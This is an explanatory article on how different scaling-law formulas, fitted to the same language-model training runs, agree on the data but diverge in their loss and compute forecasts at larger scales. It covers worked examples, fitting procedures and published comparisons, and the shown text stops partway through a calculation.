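# How rival scaling-law formulas fitted to the same training runs give different extrapolations

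## What is a scaling law, and which formulas compete?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the number of calculations used to train it. To find one, researchers train a set of small models, record how each one performs and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the performance of models at sizes nobody has trained yet. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Several different curves usually fit the same results about equally well but give different predictions for much larger models.

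### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln p over text it was not trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, for the right token. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

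N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. C is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) calculates that each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the parameter, so C ≈ 6 × N × D. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

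Developers can usually afford only one run of the largest size, and they have to choose the model's size and its data beforehand, so they fit formulas to smaller runs to predict the loss. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters, while most stayed below 1 billion. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The extrapolation distance of a prediction is the number of orders of magnitude between the predicted run and the largest run in the fit. For example, if the largest fitted run used 10^21 FLOP, a prediction for 10^24 FLOP has a distance of three. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how large that distance can be before a law stops being accurate.

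### The rival formulas

In the table, A, B, E and the exponents are fitted constants. The first five forms describe loss. The last two describe a score P, such as accuracy on a test, which rises from a starting level P₀ towards a ceiling P₁. In these two, x is the quantity being scaled, or its logarithm.

| Form | Formula | Constants | At very large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A·C^(−α) | 2 | Loss heads to zero |
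| Offset power law | L = E + A·C^(−α) | 3 | Loss levels off at E |
| Additive law | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | E if N and D both grow; E + B/D^β if only N grows |
| Coupled law | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | 6 | E if both grow; E + (B/D^β)^k if only N grows |
| Broken power law | L = E + A·C^(−c₀) × one factor [1 + (C/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ) per break | 3, plus 3 per break | E, approached at the slope of the last stretch |
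| Sigmoid | P = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)/(1 + e^(−s(x−m))) | 4 | P₁; the gap shrinks exponentially in x |
| Arctangent | P = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)·(½ + arctan(s(x−m))/π) | 4 | P₁; the gap shrinks only as 1/x |

Taking logarithms of a **pure power law** gives ln L = ln A − α·ln C, a straight line on log-log axes. Each tenfold increase in compute (C) multiplies the loss (L) by the same factor, however large C becomes. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

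In the **offset power law**, L = E + A·C^(−α), the excess loss, L − E, follows a straight line against compute on log-log axes, as Zhao and Ren (2026) set out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−α), and halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. The floor E, also called the irreducible loss, is constant, so the curve for the raw loss flattens as the excess shrinks. The compute needed to reach a chosen loss is C = (A/(L − E))^(1/α). Two fits to the same runs will generally give different values of C for the same loss, and the ratio of those values is often a more informative measure of disagreement than the gap in loss.

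**Additive law.** *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, the "entropy of natural text". A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is about 1.94, of which 1.69 comes from E, 0.08 from model size and 0.16 from data. Nearly nine tenths of the predicted loss is therefore E, a constant that no run has measured directly.

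The additive law also contains the offset law. For any compute budget C, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss. This split is called the compute-optimal allocation and is often quoted as a number of tokens per parameter, which rival fits also disagree about. With this allocation, both penalties fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the loss follows an offset power law in C alone. Its exponent is about 0.15 with the constants above.

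**Coupled law.** Under the additive law, an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model has a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion. The coupled law removes that restriction by adding an outer exponent k. At k = 1 it reduces to the additive law, and with k below 1 a larger model gains more from the same extra tokens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) looked for this interaction before choosing a formula. They used neighbouring runs in the Farseer grid, a published set of 404 language-model runs, to estimate how the benefit of more data changes with model size. Under an additive law that change would be zero, but they found it non-zero across the whole grid and mostly in the direction that k < 1 implies. Their fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on two main grids of runs. It was closer to additive, at 0.77 to 0.90, on a set of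 runs on computer code and on the original Chinchilla measurements, so the strength of the coupling seems to depend on the data and the training set-up.

The same work shows that the fitted "irreducible" loss, E, depends on the formula. On the full Farseer grid, the additive fit put E at 0.45 and the coupled fit put it at 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true irreducible loss is zero. None of the runs is large enough to show the loss flattening out, so changes in k and E can offset each other, and the data do not determine how much of the loss is constant and how much is slowly falling. A fitted E is specific to the formula and the runs, and may or may not be close to the entropy of text.

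**Broken power law.** Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power-law stretches into one smooth curve. In their formula, c₀ is the slope of the first stretch, dᵢ is the scale where break i occurs, cᵢ is the change in slope there, and fᵢ sets how gradually the curve bends. With no breaks, it reduces to the offset law. The slope changes can take either sign, so the curve can steepen after a break or rise for a while before falling, which none of the forms above can do. Caballero and colleagues note that the formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable if given enough stretches, and that runs from well before a break carry very little information about it. For a small network learning four-digit addition, the break came at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least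 720 examples.

**Saturating forms.** Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a curve for accuracy needs a ceiling. The sigmoid and the arctangent both have one. Both are S-shaped and look similar in the middle, but the sigmoid approaches its ceiling quickly and the arctangent slowly. Caballero and colleagues credit a related form for error or loss to Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022): (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^a = b·x^(−c), where L₀ is the level that random guessing achieves. This curve is flat near L₀ at small scale and near E at large scale, with a slope in between.

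Zhao and Ren, following a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, divide a learning curve into three stages. The curve starts on a plateau, where the model can do little better than guess, then declines as a power law, and finally levels off at a floor. If they are right, a single exponent describes only the middle stage, and runs that all fall within that stage provide little evidence about where it ends.

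### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted power laws without a floor, one each for N, D and C. Their joint law for N and D was coupled and also had no floor: L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D), where N_c and D_c are fitted constants and α_D plays the role of k. They saw no departure from straight lines at the upper end, but added that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language has non-zero entropy. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, using over 400 models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, added the floor and dropped the coupling. Their additive form became the standard and is usually known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test their advice. Caballero and colleagues trace the power law plus a constant to Cortes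 and colleagues in 1994. (They also list Kaplan's compute law as an example, but the equations that Kaplan and colleagues printed have no constant.) The coupled law with a floor combines Kaplan's coupling with Hoffmann's floor. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that Busbridge and colleagues had already used it in 2025, inside a law for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

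Theory has done little to narrow the choice of formula, so in practice researchers choose by how well each one fits and predicts. Kaplan and colleagues derived their joint form from three principles, called the third speculative, and said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Hoffmann and colleagues justified their separate terms with results for simpler settings, which suggest exponents of about one half, but their fitted exponents were well below that. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* derives power laws from assumptions about the geometry of the data or the rarity of its features, but these derivations model a mechanism and do not show that it operates in language models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described it as unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law.

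### How a fit works

Suppose there are 100 runs, each with an N, a D and a measured loss. For any trial values of the constants, the formula predicts a loss for each run, and the miss is r = ln(predicted) − ln(measured). Logarithms make the miss relative to the size of the loss, so predicting 2.02 when the measured loss was 2.00 counts as a miss of about 1%, and so does predicting 4.04 when it was 4.00. Fitting means searching for the constants that minimize the total penalty on these misses.

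The most familiar penalty is the square of the miss, but it lets one bad run, such as one with a poorly chosen learning rate, pull the whole fitted curve towards it. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber penalty instead, and many later papers followed them. For a miss r, this penalty equals r²/2 when |r| is below a threshold δ and δ·(|r| − δ/2) when it is above, so it grows linearly beyond the threshold. They set δ = 0.001, a miss of a tenth of a percent. A run that misses by 10% then counts about ten times as much as one that misses by 1%, compared with about ninety times as much under a squared penalty. They found that with larger values of δ, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones poorly.

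The search for the best-fitting constants can go wrong because many sets of constants fit better than all their near neighbours without being the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started the search from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result. When Li and colleagues varied the starting points on three sets of runs, with the same formula and data, the fitted law sometimes changed considerably. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, 23 do not describe how they fitted their curves. Two published laws can therefore disagree because of the fitting as well as the formula, and the cleanest comparisons use the same fitting procedure for every formula.

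### What it means to fit equally well

Two formulas fit equally well when their errors on the same runs are of similar size. A formula with more constants nearly always fits slightly better on the runs used to fit it. For example, the coupled law contains the additive law as a special case, so its best fit cannot be worse. Chance also limits how precisely fits can be compared. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed. Li and colleagues surveyed scaling-law papers, and most of those that reported their number of data points fitted their laws to fewer than 50. With so few points, a small difference in average error is a weak reason to prefer one formula.

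Many papers report the quality of a fit as R², the share of the variation in loss that the formula accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. If the losses in a set of runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the formula's typical error is 0.03, R² is 1 − 0.03²/0.5², or 0.996. Almost any smooth falling curve will score that well, since most of the variation is the difference between tiny models and larger ones. On the Farseer runs, the additive law reached 0.995 and the coupled law 0.998, but Videau and colleagues found the additive law several times less accurate at the edges of the grid.

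The better test is to predict held-out runs, which researchers leave out of the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the additive law this way, on held-out runs that used up to 1,024 times the compute of the fitted ones. The average Huber penalty was 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs and 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the held-out runs. With δ = 0.001, these penalties correspond to typical errors of a little under 1% and about 9%, respectively.

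Even when the formula is right, forecasts inevitably lose some accuracy with distance, because a small error in the exponent has a larger effect with every further order of magnitude. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with artificial data from a known power law, where the 90% band around the forecast widens steadily beyond the last run. But their calculation of the band assumes that the formula and its floor are correct, so a forecaster who has picked the wrong formula can get a band that is just as narrow.

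## How can curves that agree on the data disagree beyond it?

Suppose a developer trains five models with 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the losses follow the offset power law L = 1.7 + 1.3·(C/10^20)^(−0.15) with no noise. The developer does not know this formula and tries two others. For a pure power law, least squares on the logarithm of the loss gives L = 3.022·(C/10^20)^(−0.0651). For an offset law with a guessed floor of 1.2, least squares gives L = 1.2 + 1.811·(C/10^20)^(−0.108).

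| Training compute (FLOP) | Floor 1.7 (true curve) | Floor 1.2 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.536 | 3.522 | 3.511 |
| 10^19.5 | 3.245 | 3.251 | 3.257 |
| 10^20 | 3.000 | 3.011 | 3.022 |
| 10^20.5 | 2.794 | 2.799 | 2.804 |
| 10^21 (largest run) | 2.620 | 2.612 | 2.601 |
| 10^22 | 2.352 | 2.301 | 2.239 |
| 10^23 | 2.161 | 2.059 | 1.928 |
| 10^24 | 2.027 | 1.870 | 1.659 |

The pure power law fits all five runs to within 0.7% (R² = 0.997), and the law with a floor of 1.2 fits them to within 0.4% (R² = 0.999). At 10^24 FLOP, an extrapolation distance of three, the true loss is about 2.03. The law with a floor of 1.2 predicts about 1.87, and the pure power law predicts about 1.66, which is 18% too low.

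The disagreement is much larger when the question is how much compute a given loss requires:

| Target loss | Floor 1.7 (true curve) | Floor 1.2 | No floor | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.4 |
| 2.2 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 31 |
| 1.7 | Never | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^23 | No limit |

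For a loss just below that of the largest run, the choice of formula hardly changes the estimate of the compute needed. For a loss of 2.0, the estimates differ by a factor of 31, which shifts any forecast of when developers will be able to afford that much compute. For a loss of 1.7, the pure power law predicts that a large but imaginable training run would be enough, while the true curve never falls that low.

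### From a gap in loss to a gap in compute

The offset law can be written as ln(L − E) = ln A − α·ln C. Differentiating it gives the slope of the loss against the logarithm of compute:

dL/d(ln C) = −α(L − E)

Near any point on the curve, an error of δ in the loss therefore corresponds to an error of δ/(α(L − E)) in ln C, which multiplies the compute by

exp(δ / (α(L − E))).

The denominator, α(L − E), is small because the compute exponent α is typically well below 1 and the excess loss, L − E, shrinks as models grow. On the true curve, α(L − E) is 0.138 at 10^21 FLOP and 0.049 at 10^24. An error of 0.02 nats, about what Kaplan and colleagues estimated for the variation between random seeds, corresponds to 16% more compute at 10^21 FLOP and 50% more at 10^24.

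The formula is accurate only for small errors, because the slope changes along the curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the true curve is 0.157 nats above the curve with a floor of 1.2. With δ = 0.157, the formula estimates that the true curve needs about 25 times the compute to fall by that amount. The exact factor is 78, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. Increasing compute tenfold from 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.095 nats.

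### The trade-off between floor and exponent

The three curves agree on the data because each combines a different floor with a different exponent. Five runs over two orders of magnitude pin down two quantities well, the loss in the middle of the range and the slope there. At 10^20 FLOP, the true curve has a loss of 3.0 and a slope of 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.195 nats for each unit of ln C (about 0.45 nats for each tenfold increase). A rival curve matches that slope if

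α = 0.195 / (3.0 − E).

A floor of 1.7 gives an exponent of 0.15. A floor of 1.2 gives 0.108 and a floor of zero gives 0.065, the exponents that least squares found. Any floor below 3 can be paired with an exponent that matches the level and slope of the data, so the level and slope don't determine the floor.

The curves still differ in curvature, which is how quickly the slope flattens. The second derivative, α²(L − E), is 0.029 at 10^20 FLOP for the true curve, 0.021 for the curve with a floor of 1.2, and 0.013 for the pure power law, which has no floor. If the pure power law matched the true curve exactly in the middle of the range, this difference would leave them about 0.04 nats apart at either end. Least squares shifts the fitted curve upwards to spread the error, so the largest error is about half that.

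The effect of curvature grows with the square of the range. If the five runs instead covered four orders of magnitude, from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, the best pure power law would miss by up to 2.9%, about four times as much. Adding more runs inside the original range would reduce the effect of noise but would not widen the gap between the curves.

The same trade-off appears in real runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted an offset law in compute and found an exponent of about 0.048 when it restricted the floor to small values and about 0.074 when it allowed a larger floor. The paper's explanation is that the runs pass through an early steep regime and a later gradual one, which a single exponent cannot describe. That may well be right for those runs, but the constructed example shows the same sensitivity with only one regime. An exponent quoted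 without its floor is hard to interpret because it describes how fast the gap between the loss and that floor shrinks.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) made a similar comparison with six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger, so these runs did provide evidence for a constant. Because the amount of data was fixed, that constant includes the loss due to limited data as well as E. The paper also warns against subtracting an estimated floor and then fitting a straight line to the remainder. Close to the floor the remainder is tiny, so the floor would have to be known extremely accurately.

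In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling-law formula to independent samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimated floors, E, varied widely. Because the penalty terms shrink with scale and the floor does not, comparing two models by extrapolation eventually means comparing two unreliable estimates of E.

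Such disagreement can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs of the transformer, the standard network for language models. "Pre-norm" places the normalization layers before each block of computation, and "post-norm" places them after it. When each design had its own fitted floor, post-norm appeared to perform better at scales beyond those tested. When the two shared one floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The two fits were about equally accurate on a held-out model size, so that test did not show which to trust. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm, partly because it was better near the data, where they trusted the curves most, and partly because post-norm was harder to tune.

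### Which runs steer the forecast

Errors in some runs affect a forecast much more than errors in others. When ordinary least squares fits a pure power law to the logarithms, the predicted log loss at any scale is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. Lourie and colleagues give the weight of run j, also known as its leverage, as

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S.

Here K is the number of runs, u_j is the log compute of run j, ū is the average of the u_j, u* is the log compute of the forecast, and S is the sum of (u_j − ū)² over all runs. An error in run j changes the forecast by h_j times that error. The weight h_j is larger for runs farther from the middle of the range and for more distant forecasts.

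Their formula applies when the floor is known. If the floor must also be estimated, the fit has a third constant, and the weights are larger and follow a different pattern. The table gives both sets of weights for a forecast at 10^24 FLOP in the constructed example. The last column comes from the same kind of calculation for an offset law with all three constants free, and holds for small errors.

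| Run whose measured loss is 1% too high | Change in forecast, pure power law | Change in forecast, offset law with free floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | −1.4% | +4.5% |
| 10^19.5 | −0.6% | −3.6% |
| 10^20 | +0.2% | −5.4% |
| 10^20.5 | +1.0% | −1.6% |
| 10^21 | +1.8% | +7.0% |

A pure power law's extrapolation depends mostly on the two end runs and hardly at all on the middle one. If the formula also has a free floor, the largest run matters most, but the middle run matters a lot too, because the floor depends on curvature, which is estimated by comparing the middle run with the ends.

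An error in the smallest run also moves the two forecasts in opposite directions. If that run's loss is too high, the straight-line fit becomes steeper and its forecast falls. The same error makes the offset law's fit more curved, which raises its floor and its forecast.

This matters because small models are the most likely to have a loss that is too high. A badly chosen hyperparameter (a training setting such as the learning rate) can only raise a model's loss above the best it could achieve, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings. For models of 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million. They could not recover a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.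 They recommend choosing the number of settings to try at each size based on its leverage and the compute each trial takes, so that small models, which have high leverage and need little compute, get by far the most trials. They have not yet tested this plan.

The weights also explain why a wrong formula can look more dependable than the right one. If each of the five runs has independent noise of 1%, the forecast at 10^24 FLOP has a standard deviation of 2.6% under the pure power law and about 11% under the offset law with a free floor. Repeated experiments fitted with the pure power law would therefore give similar forecasts, but they would be about 18% too low.

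### When low noise can tell the curves apart

In the constructed example, the two rival curves do not quite fit the noise-free losses. Both are too low at the ends of the range and too high in the middle. Whether real measurements would reveal this depends on how large the misses are relative to the noise. A simple measure is the total miss (the square root of the sum of the squared misses) divided by the noise in a single run. The total miss is 1.4% for the pure power law and 0.67% for the law with a floor of 1.2. A ratio of about 1 is indistinguishable from chance, while a ratio well above 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

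Published noise levels fall on both sides of this line:

| Standard deviation between seeds (nats) | Ratio for no floor | Ratio for floor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.016 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.0027 | 15 | 7.5 |

The first row uses the rough estimate by Kaplan and colleagues. The second is the largest value that *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured when it trained several versions of models with 58 and 134 million parameters, using three seeds for each. The third comes from *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), for a well-tuned model with 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. (The ratios treat each value as a share of a loss of 3.0.)

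At the two higher noise levels, five runs could not rule out a floor of 1.2 and would give at best suggestive evidence against having no floor. At the lowest noise level, they would rule out both. Repeating runs with new seeds helps, because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. With noise of 0.016 nats, about six runs at every size would be needed to raise the ratio for the floor of 1.2 to 3. But repeats don't reduce errors shared by all the runs at one size, such as those from a poor learning rate.

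Ruling out two particular curves still leaves many others that are closer to the truth. Even with noise of 0.0027 nats and the right formula, the forecast at 10^24 FLOP would have a standard deviation of about 1%, or 0.02 nats. By the formula above, a difference of that size in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute.

A pattern in the misses can also show that a standard formula is wrong. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fitted the additive law to several groups of runs, averaged the misses over different amounts of data and repeated runs, and plotted them against model size. In the groups whose fault setting was above zero, the misses followed a clear curve. Adding a curvature term to the law reduced them to roughly the size of the variation between repeated runs. This check takes almost no effort and can reveal problems with a formula that a high R² hides, but only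 within the range of the runs.

### Breaks beyond the data

So far, we have assumed that the true curve keeps the same form at every scale. Suppose instead that it follows L = 1.7 + 1.3·(C/10^20)^(−0.15) up to the largest run and then departs from it. Every measured loss stays the same, so every residual, R² and test of fit does too. More seeds or more runs within the measured range would not reveal the departure.

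Two curves can differ slightly over the data and still be impossible to tell apart there. If the break is sharp, the broken power law multiplies the excess loss by a factor that stays very close to 1 until shortly before the break. Suppose the largest run used 10^21 FLOP and the break is at 10^22 FLOP, with a sharpness constant f of 0.2. If the exponent changes at the break from 0.15 to 0.05 or to 0.25, the excess loss at 10^21 FLOP changes by less than one part in a million, which no real experiment could detect. At 10^24 FLOP, the loss is 2.22 if the exponent changes to 0.05 and 1.91 if it changes to 0.25, compared with 2.03 without a break. Reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP with the 0.05 exponent and 2 × 10^23 FLOP with the 0.25 exponent.

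Gradual breaks are easier to anticipate. With f = 1, the same break would already change the loss at 10^21 FLOP by about 0.3%, though a formula without a break would match part of that change when its constants were fitted.

Caballero and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for breaks, but such a formula can only describe a break that has left some trace in the data. In their experiment on four-digit addition, the forecast succeeded only when the fit included runs from beyond the break. Noise was not the main obstacle, because each point was an average over more than a thousand seeds.

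A forecast that extends a smooth curve therefore assumes that no sharp break lies ahead. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the fitted runs, such as from larger models of a similar kind. Without that evidence, a broken power law with a break beyond the fitted range is as consistent with the runs as any other curve, and it can bend either way.

### Different fits of the same formula

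Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, distinguish two ways that fitting the same formula to the same runs can give different forecasts. The search for constants may stop at values that fit clearly worse than the best available, or it may find nearly the best values when very different ones fit almost as well. They call the second case a Rashomon effect, a statistical term for many models fitting the same data about equally well.

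Their first demonstration uses artificial data. The true curve consists of two pure power laws that meet at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, where the exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33. They took ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, added 2% random noise and fitted the three-constant offset law with the usual Huber penalty. They ran the search twice, starting once near the constants of each power law, and got two different fits whose penalties differed by less than 0.12%. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the compute of the largest data point, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

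Mlodozeniec and Frei chose the true curve so that several fits would do well, so 74.6 is an example of what can happen, not an estimate of what usually happens. The fits are also poor in absolute terms. The lowest reported penalty corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, three times the noise, so plotting the misses would probably have cast doubt on the formula. The rival curves in the earlier constructed example, by contrast, came within 1% of every run.

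#### How to find every good fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound, which can rule out a better fit, unlike the usual search from many starting points. They first rewrite the law so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. They do this by replacing the exponent α with e^(−α), and the coefficient A with the size of its term at the smallest scale in the data.

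The search then works with boxes, each of which allows a range of values for every constant:

1. Setting all the constants to their lowest values in the box gives the lowest loss that the box can predict for each run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest.
2. If a measured loss lies outside this range, every fit in the box must miss that run by at least the distance to the range. Averaging the penalties on these unavoidable misses gives a minimum penalty for the whole box.
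3. If that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the process.

The search stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. In the artificial example, this proved that the better of the two fits had a penalty within 0.02% of the lowest possible.

To find the range of forecasts, a variation of the method examines boxes in order of the highest loss they could predict at the target scale, starting with the highest, and discards those that contain no nearly optimal fit. It stops at the first box in which every fit is nearly optimal, and the highest prediction in that box becomes the upper edge of the band. A similar search that starts with the lowest predictions finds the lower edge. For all fits within 1% of the lowest penalty, the band at 3 × 10^23 FLOP ran from 0.120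 to 0.239, a factor of about two.

#### Four real sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei then fitted the five-constant additive law to four published sets of language-model runs.

| Set of runs | Number of runs fitted | Training compute (FLOP) | Scale of the forecast (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |
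| Apple DCLM | 149 | 1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

For each set, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, close to the 4,500 that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and recorded the penalty of the best result. They then searched for other constants with an equal or lower penalty, and chose those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest fitted run, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Judged only by the penalty, the standard fit was no better than either extreme.

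Part of this spread comes from imperfect optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound to show that the standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Where the excess is 2%, the alternatives are all close to the best possible fit, so most of the spread is probably genuine ambiguity. Where it is 180%, the comparison includes any fit with up to 2.8 times the lowest penalty, and a better search would exclude many of them. More starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 points happened to find a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

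They could not say exactly how much of the spread would remain after perfect optimization, because the worst-case running time of branch and bound rises exponentially with the number of constants. In the three-constant example, each edge of the band took less than a minute to compute at each scale, but bands for five constants at a tight enough tolerance exceeded their compute budget. For the real runs they used an ordinary search to find the extremes, which may have missed more extreme fits. The range of 14 to 146 may therefore be too narrow to cover all the fits that match the standard one, and it is too wide as an estimate of the ambiguity that would remain after a perfect search.

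The bands leave out two other sources of error. The first is noise in the measured losses, which would have been different with another seed. Because the bands ignore this noise, the cut-off the researchers chose, "within 1% of the lowest penalty", does not correspond to a confidence level. The second is the choice of formula, since the bands cover only one. In the artificial example, the true curve gives a loss of 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the entire certified band of 0.120 to 0.239. The band is too high because the offset law was fitted as if the change of slope at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP were the approach to a floor, and the true curve has no such floor.

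## How far apart are predicted losses when rival forms are fitted to the same language-model runs?

The bands in the last example cover different fits of a single formula. Videau and colleagues changed the formula but kept the runs and the fitting method the same. They compared the additive law, the coupled law and the Farseer law, which has nine constants. Within the range of the runs, the additive and coupled laws both had average errors below 1%. On three larger runs, with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the same set, the additive law had an average error of 5.2% and the coupled law 0.7%. On a different set of larger runs, the two laws had almost the same error.

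### The runs and the fits

The comparison uses two grids of training runs, each combining many model sizes with many amounts of data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published the runs in the Farseer grid in *Predictable Scale*, along with the Farseer law. Videau and colleagues trained the models in the other grid, SK-Grid, themselves.

| | Farseer grid | SK-Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the grid | 404 | 134 |
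| Parameters | 100 million to 6.4 billion | 134 million to 4.9 billion |
| Tokens | 1 to 512 billion | 0.3 to 316 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10^18 to 4.1 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^16 to 9.9 × 10^20 |
| Held out: largest models | 36 | 7 |
| Held out: most data | 66 | 33 |
| Extra "far" runs | 7, with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters | 3, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters |

The paper's appendix counts 125 runs in SK-Grid, not 134. Videau and colleagues tested each law on the held-out runs and the far runs after fitting it to the rest, which was 302 runs on the Farseer grid and, by subtraction, 94 on SK-Grid. They used the Huber penalty with a threshold of 0.05, so misses of up to about 5% are penalized by their square, and gave every law 2,000 restarts. They repeated each fit five times, leaving out a different random part of the runs each time, and averaged the errors.

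| Average error (%) | Additive law | Coupled law | Farseer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid, within range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.73 |
| Farseer grid, largest models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Farseer grid, most data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| Farseer grid, far runs | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| SK-Grid, within range | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| SK-Grid, largest models | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| SK-Grid, most data | 1.44 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
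| SK-Grid, far runs | 5.17 | 0.70 | 3.98 |

On SK-Grid, R² within the fitted range was 0.992 for the additive law and 0.998 for the coupled law, and their average errors differed by half a percentage point. On the three far runs, at about 10^22 FLOP, the additive law's error was seven times as large as the coupled law's. Another three far runs could give a different gap. The spread between the five fits is small (0.28 points for the additive law and 0.39 for the coupled law), but it measures how much the forecasts depend on the fitted runs, not on the choice of far runs.

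Videau and colleagues also tested a forecast closer to what developers do. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, and predicted those 112 runs from the runs with less compute. The average error was 0.60% for the coupled law and 2.34% for the additive law. The additive law did worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, a range that includes the familiar ratio of 20. Its error there was 3.47%, compared with 0.88% for the coupled law. A plain offset power law in compute, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 0.77% in that range. Each fit needs only three constants, but it can't predict the loss at any other ratio.

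### Three orders of magnitude further out

No one has published a run that would test these fits at the scale of a large commercial model, but the fitted constants show how far apart the predictions are. The figures below are a calculation from the rounded SK-Grid constants that Videau and colleagues report, and do not appear in their paper. The two fitted laws are

Additive: L = 1.75 + 500/N^0.34 + 710/D^0.31

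Coupled: L = 1.14 + (5.3 × 10^6/N^0.73 + 7.1 × 10^6/D^0.63)^0.31

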